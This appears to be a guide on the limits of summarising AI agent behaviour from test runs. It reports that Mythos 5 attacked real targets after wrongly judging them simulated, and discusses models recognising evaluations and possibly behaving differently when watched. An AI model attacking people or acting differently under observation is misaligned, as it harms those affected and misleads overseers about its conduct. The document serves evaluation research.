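An estimated rate doesn't show what the behaviour looks like. A tester could provoke the behaviour by instructing or training a model to show it, but the examples may not be realistic. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared provoked examples with natural ones found by sampling a billion responses from a small model. Instructing the model took little compute, but the examples remained very different from the natural ones. Training the model on natural examples needed about a million model calls to do as well as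 instructions, and improved further with more calls. None of the methods produced realistic examples with little compute, so a summary that includes provoked examples should label them.

### Situations the agent never met

A summary often makes a claim about all situations of some kind, even though the agent has met only a few of them. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) shows when a limited number of tests can support such a claim.

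Claims about average performance are the easier case. Suppose a delivery robot works in two cities with the same kinds of street in different proportions.

| Kind of street | Robot's failure rate | Share of trips in city A | Share of trips in city B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1% | 80% | 40% |
| Busy | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| With roadworks | 20% | 5% | 20% |

Weighting the failure rates by the shares gives an average of 2.55% for city A and 6.4% for city B. One set of tests is enough for both cities, because every kind of street in either city appears in the tests. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests needed for *m* environments grows no faster than

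(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

Here ε is the error the tester will accept in each average, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger error. V measures how poorly the best single mix of tests covers the environments:

V = min over q of the largest Σ (pᵢ(z) − q(z))² / q(z)

Here, pᵢ(z) is the share of situation *z* in environment *i*, and q(z) is its share in the tests. The sum covers all situations, and "largest" means the sum for the worst-covered environment. If half the test streets follow city A's proportions and half follow city B's, the sum is 0.17 for each city, so V is at most 0.17. If *m* cities have no kind of street in common, V is m − 1, and testing them together saves nothing.

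The practical remedy is to list the kinds of situation expected in use and test them all, including rare ones. If city B also has trams but the tests don't include any, reweighting the results can't show how the robot deals with trams.

Claims that an agent never fails are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues compare a program that never fails with one that fails only on a hidden block of consecutive inputs. If the block is placed at random and contains 101 of 2³⁰ possible inputs (about 1.07 billion), a tester who tries 2.6 million inputs, however they are chosen, will miss it at least 75% of the time and see identical results from the two programs.

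If the tester picks the inputs at random, 2.6 million passes support the claim that fewer than about one input in 870,000 fails, but not the claim that none ever fails. Wu and colleagues prove this limit for simple logical circuits and expect similar results for neural networks. The proof shows that tests from the outside can't rule out a hidden fault in general, not that any particular agent has one.

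Knowing how the agent works can make a general claim possible. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether an odd number of certain input digits are 1. Any two different parity functions give different outputs on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that a program computes some parity function, ten random tests will detect an incorrect one more than 99.9% of the time.

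The same reasoning can apply to the agent that plays Link. Suppose its code shows that its moves in a fight depend only on which of four sides of Link Ganon is on and which of four directions Link faces. That gives 16 combinations, so 16 successful tests cover every fight on the grid. Without the code, the same tests would show only how the agent acted in those 16 cases. Wu and colleagues advise people who certify a system to state the assumptions behind their claims, and people who write summaries should do the same.

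### What the agent can do and what it will do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses "propensity" to mean what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Neither a capability model nor a record of past runs is enough to predict what an agent will do without being asked.

Every winning game with Link includes a fight, because he can't leave until he has defeated Ganon. The capability model shows that the agent can defeat Ganon, and the recordings show that it does. Neither shows whether it would attack Ganon if the door were already open and nobody had asked for a fight. A tester has to run the agent under those conditions to find out.

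Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, combined both kinds of measurement for language models. More capability always helps with a task, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. They therefore make the probability of success proportional to

σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and *l* and *u* are the limits between which the task goes well. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how sharply success falls at the limits.

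Suppose an agent that likes red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red makes the agent choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, it may choose correctly. The agent can compare the amounts in both cases, so a list of its capabilities wouldn't explain the difference. In the study, capabilities and tendencies together predicted the models' performance better than either did alone. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions given to models that the researchers had pushed towards each tendency, rather than from watching agents act on their own initiative.

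Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test from that incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently launched attacks in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies.

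A better test gives the agent an opportunity to act without telling it to, and repeats the situation with an explicit request. If the agent acts only when asked, it has the ability but shows no tendency to use it unprompted in that kind of situation. If it fails both times, the tester can't yet tell whether it would act if it could.

### Why the agent did it

Different goals can produce the same behaviour, so "it wants the key" goes beyond the evidence of an agent that fetches the key first. The agent may simply go to the nearest object, and the key may have been nearer than Ganon in every recorded game. Two changes to the game would separate three explanations:

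| Explanation | Key farther away than Ganon | Key nearest, but door already open |
|---|---|---|
| It collects keys for their own sake | Fetches the key first | Fetches the key |
| It fetches the key because the door needs it | Fetches the key first | Leaves the key |
| It goes to whatever is nearest | Fights Ganon first | Fetches the key |

Until these tests are run, a summary should report only that the agent fetched the key first. It can then add which explanation fits, though other goals might lead to the same behaviour in all of these games.

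In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) studied how much such tests help a language model work out how an unknown system behaves. The systems were rules for generating strings of letters, an equation from economics, and short programs that turn a list of numbers into one number. The model, GPT-4o, either saw only examples of inputs and outputs or could also try inputs of its own.

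When GPT-4o only observed a system, it did best with about 10 examples and didn't improve when it had up to 100, while a statistical method that weighed possible rules against the data kept getting better. When GPT-4o started with 10 examples and then ran its own tests, its answers improved on all three kinds of system. In one case, the hidden rule was some As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o first described the numbers of As and Bs as independent, then tested strings with different numbers of each and corrected its description.

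The researchers found two common mistakes in the answers GPT-4o gave after only watching. For programs, 17 of 20 failed answers were too complicated and assumed structure that wasn't there. For the equation, 16 of 20 failed answers overlooked information in the examples. A summariser that reads transcripts could make similar mistakes, by inventing an elaborate strategy or giving a vague description.

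Llama 3.3 70B benefited much less from seeing the results of GPT-4o's tests than from running its own. With GPT-4o's results, it did about as well as when it had only watched, or slightly better. GPT-4o also did worse when it saw its own earlier test results as plain examples. The benefit seems to come partly from forming a guess and then trying to prove it wrong. If a simulator is available, a designer should therefore let the summarising model state its guesses and choose the next tests.

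These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and the systems always gave the same output for the same input. Newer models may learn more from watching. But if two explanations predict the same actions in every recorded run, no reader can choose between them from the recordings alone.

The reasons a language-model agent writes down aren't enough to establish why it acted. In the recreated AISI test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A summary can accurately report this reasoning without claiming that it caused the attacks. To test whether it did, researchers could make it unmistakable that the targets are real and see whether the attacks stop.

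### Agents that suspect a test

A language-model agent may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

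A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has looked for effects on the model's choices, using tools that read its internal activity and a judge that scores what they find. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the scores linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without this information, readers can't correct a summary for the effect. There is good reason to expect an effect, since OpenAI states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some tests of their behaviour.

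Suppose an agent never misbehaved in 1,000 test runs, but in 960 of them it considered that it might be in a test. A summary of these runs mainly describes how the agent behaves when it thinks someone may be checking. Only the other 40 runs show how it acts without any sign of suspicion. No misbehaviour in 40 runs is compatible with a true misbehaviour rate of up to 7.2%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 runs. The agent may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

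Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. An agent that wrongly decides its targets are simulated can harm real people, as Mythos 5 did.

The best remedy is to compare test runs with records of real use. Williams and colleagues found that signs of test awareness were about as common in replayed real conversations as in real traffic, and far less common than in traditional tests. Where real records aren't available, the summary should say that all the runs were tests and report how often the agent mentioned being tested. AISI gives a similar caution about its own results and adds that it tests only a limited number of scenarios.

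### Averages that describe no run

Suppose a coding agent completes 100 tasks and is summarised as asking roughly five questions before changing any files. In 50 of the tasks, the user mentioned a deadline and the agent asked nothing. In each of the other 50, it asked ten questions. The average is correct, but the agent didn't ask close to five questions in any task. A user who read the summary and then mentioned a deadline would expect a few questions, but the agent would change the files without asking any.

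The average also depends on which tasks the tester chose. If 80 of the 100 tasks had mentioned a deadline, the same agent would have averaged two questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise single scores for a model's tendencies because such scores can change with the mix of test situations even if the model stays the same.

To avoid this, the writer should look at the spread of results before summarising them. If the results form two groups, the writer should find out what separates them and describe each group separately, as in "It asked ten questions when there was no deadline and none when there was." Wu and colleagues use a separate average for each environment, which they call a risk profile. They also show that, when environments have nothing in common, finding the worst one takes about as many tests as measuring them all.

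Splitting the runs leaves less evidence for each group. If 50 runs cover five conditions equally, each condition has only 10, and a behaviour that never appeared in those 10 could still occur in up to 26% of runs under that condition. The writer should therefore split the runs only where the difference would affect a reader's decision, and collect more runs for those conditions.

### Which claims a summary can support

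| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "It usually fetches the key first in layouts like these" | A summary with counts |
| "It wins less often when Ganon starts near Link" | A summary with separate results for each condition |
| "It deleted a feature while fixing this bug" | A specific question about that run |
| "It leaks private data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs" | About 30,000 clean, independent runs that resemble use, and a search known to find leaks |
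| "It leaves Ganon alone when it doesn't have to fight" | A targeted test with the door open |
| "It fetches the key because the door needs it" | Targeted tests in which other goals would lead to different actions |
| "It never deletes files without permission" | A proof from its code, or controls that make such deletion impossible |
| "It behaves well because it cares about users, not because it suspects a test" | Records of real use, targeted tests and inspection of its internals |

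Inspecting an agent's internals matters most when the agent may be hiding something. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, argues that a system that can deceive and recognise tests could look harmless in an evaluation and behave differently in use. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals so they can detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Evaluators could also change the internal activity directly and see whether the behaviour changes, which is stronger evidence of a causal link than finding that the two occur together.

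Such methods still require interpretation. Anthropic's figure of 43%, for example, depends on a judge's reading of the internal evidence. A writer without access to the agent's internals should leave out claims about hidden motives and describe what the agent did: "In 200 test runs, the agent deleted no files without permission. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 190 of them."
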